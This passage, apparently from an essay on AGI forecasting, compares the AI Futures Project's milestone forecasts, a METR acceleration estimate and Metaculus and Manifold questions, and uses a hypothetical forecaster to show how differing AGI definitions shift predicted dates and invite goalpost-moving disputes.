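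The experts may have been too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a test measured one model at 3.1 hours.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several narrower milestones instead of a single date for AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first milestone below, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the other two.

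| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028, as of April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

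The date for the Automated Coder is Daniel Kokotajlo's median from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It is out of date because the group now expects AI to replace researchers in 2027. The other two forecasts are from November 10, 2026, and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

The main reason for the November update was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%.

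They then extended several trends into the future. Most of these gave a date in 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and one gave mid-2028. But the trends aren't independent evidence, since several rely on the same report or on Anthropic's own figures. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These are changes of belief, because the milestone stayed the same. Comparisons with the original scenario are less exact because the definition changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required an AI that could do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, whereas the newer definition is based on which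 workforce a company would prefer.

Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He uses the group's own milestone, so he and the group disagree about how fast AI will improve rather than about the definition.

A Superhuman AI Researcher might not be AGI by any of the main definitions. It could replace every researcher at an AI company and still be bad at calming an angry customer or managing a hotel. It would pass something like Nilsson's employment test for one occupation. Forecasters care about it because it could quickly build better AI, including a Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

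That last milestone is much closer to AGI. It is stricter than DeepMind's Competent AGI, which requires only median skill. In Sarma and colleagues' description, it also includes adapting to new situations and learning new skills. A model with fixed weights could qualify only if it learned well enough from its notes and context. But the milestone covers only cognitive work, so reaching it wouldn't guarantee success at the physical jobs in OpenAI's charter.

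Neither milestone explicitly requires a single trained model. A collection of specialists that could do all white-collar work would seem to count as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but it would not meet Metaculus's requirement for a unified system. Metaculus also requires that the system be able to control a robot. So someone could consistently expect a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2027 and Metaculus's general AI in 2030.

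### One forecaster, several dates

Suppose a forecaster named Dana has the following beliefs and never changes them. Each column includes the requirements of the one before it.

| By the end of | One model matches skilled workers at most office tasks | It also learns durably on the job | It also has no cognitive gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 2032 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 2038 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

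If someone asks Dana when AGI will arrive, her 50% date depends on what they mean by it.

| What "AGI" means | Dana's date |
|---|---|
| One model that can do most office tasks, roughly DeepMind's Competent AGI | 2028 |
| A system that can also keep learning after release, as Goertzel wants | 2032 |
| A system with no cognitive gaps, as Hendrycks and colleagues require | 2038 |
| OpenAI's charter | None, because her beliefs don't cover physical work |

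A journalist who interviewed Dana in January using the first definition and in June using the third could report that a leading forecaster had pushed AGI back by ten years, even though both dates were correct and Dana had not changed her mind.

Dropping the requirement for a single model could move the date earlier. If Dana thinks a collection of models will match people at most office tasks a year before a single model does, her earliest AGI date becomes 2027.

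Different definitions can also hide disagreement. Suppose Dana and another forecaster, Ben, both say 2032, but Ben uses the first definition and Dana uses the second. Ben expects one model to match office workers four years later than Dana does. If both used Ben's definition, their dates would differ, even though neither had learned anything new.

New evidence may also change some dates and not others. If researchers find a much better way for models to retain what they learn, Dana might move her second date from 2032 to 2030. Her first date would stay at 2028 because it doesn't depend on durable learning. A reader who knows only whether her "AGI date" moved can't tell what she thinks of the discovery.

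Dana could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the first table instead of a single date. Readers could then apply whichever definition matters to them.

### Moving the goalposts

A fixed test doesn't end the argument if its author can reject the result. If a machine passes and the author still refuses to call it AGI, critics will say the author has changed the standard. But the test may have measured something easier than what the author cared about.

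Metaculus's questions show how hard it can be to tell whether a change of terms moves the goalposts. The older version of the first question used "artificial general intelligence" for the criteria that now define "weakly general AI", so the same achievement now earns a lesser title. But the question's original text had already described its bar as "arguably somewhat lower" than that of a related question. The test itself also did not change, so people can still check the old forecasts against it.

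The stronger question may have the same problem. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether its creator would feel comfortable calling a system AGI once it met Metaculus's criteria for general AI. If so, the answer is "no". At one point the market's probability that the question was too weak was 76%, though very little money was involved.

No system has met these criteria yet, so the author hasn't had to reject one. But the author has already raised the concern that a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself might still meet them.

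Suppose a system meets the criteria in 2030 but the author refuses to call it AGI. If the system can't learn bookkeeping after a month in an accounts department, the criteria were a bad proxy, a kind of failure the author had warned about. If it learns bookkeeping and every other job people give it, but the author now insists that AGI must have a sense of humor, the author has changed the standard.

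The bet can't distinguish these cases because its outcome depends on how the author feels when the time comes. The author's idea of AGI could become stricter by 2030 without anyone noticing, perhaps because people will be used to machines that would seem astonishing today.

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast has a milder version of this problem. Its date depends on when most panelists agree that AGI exists, so the date could move later if they became harder to impress. The written criteria limit this, but the panelists still have to judge whether a system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

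People who design tests can make their later objections more credible by writing down what the test is meant to stand for and which failures would make them reject a system that passes. The Manifold bet's creator did part of this by naming rigidity as a concern, but left the final decision to a feeling.
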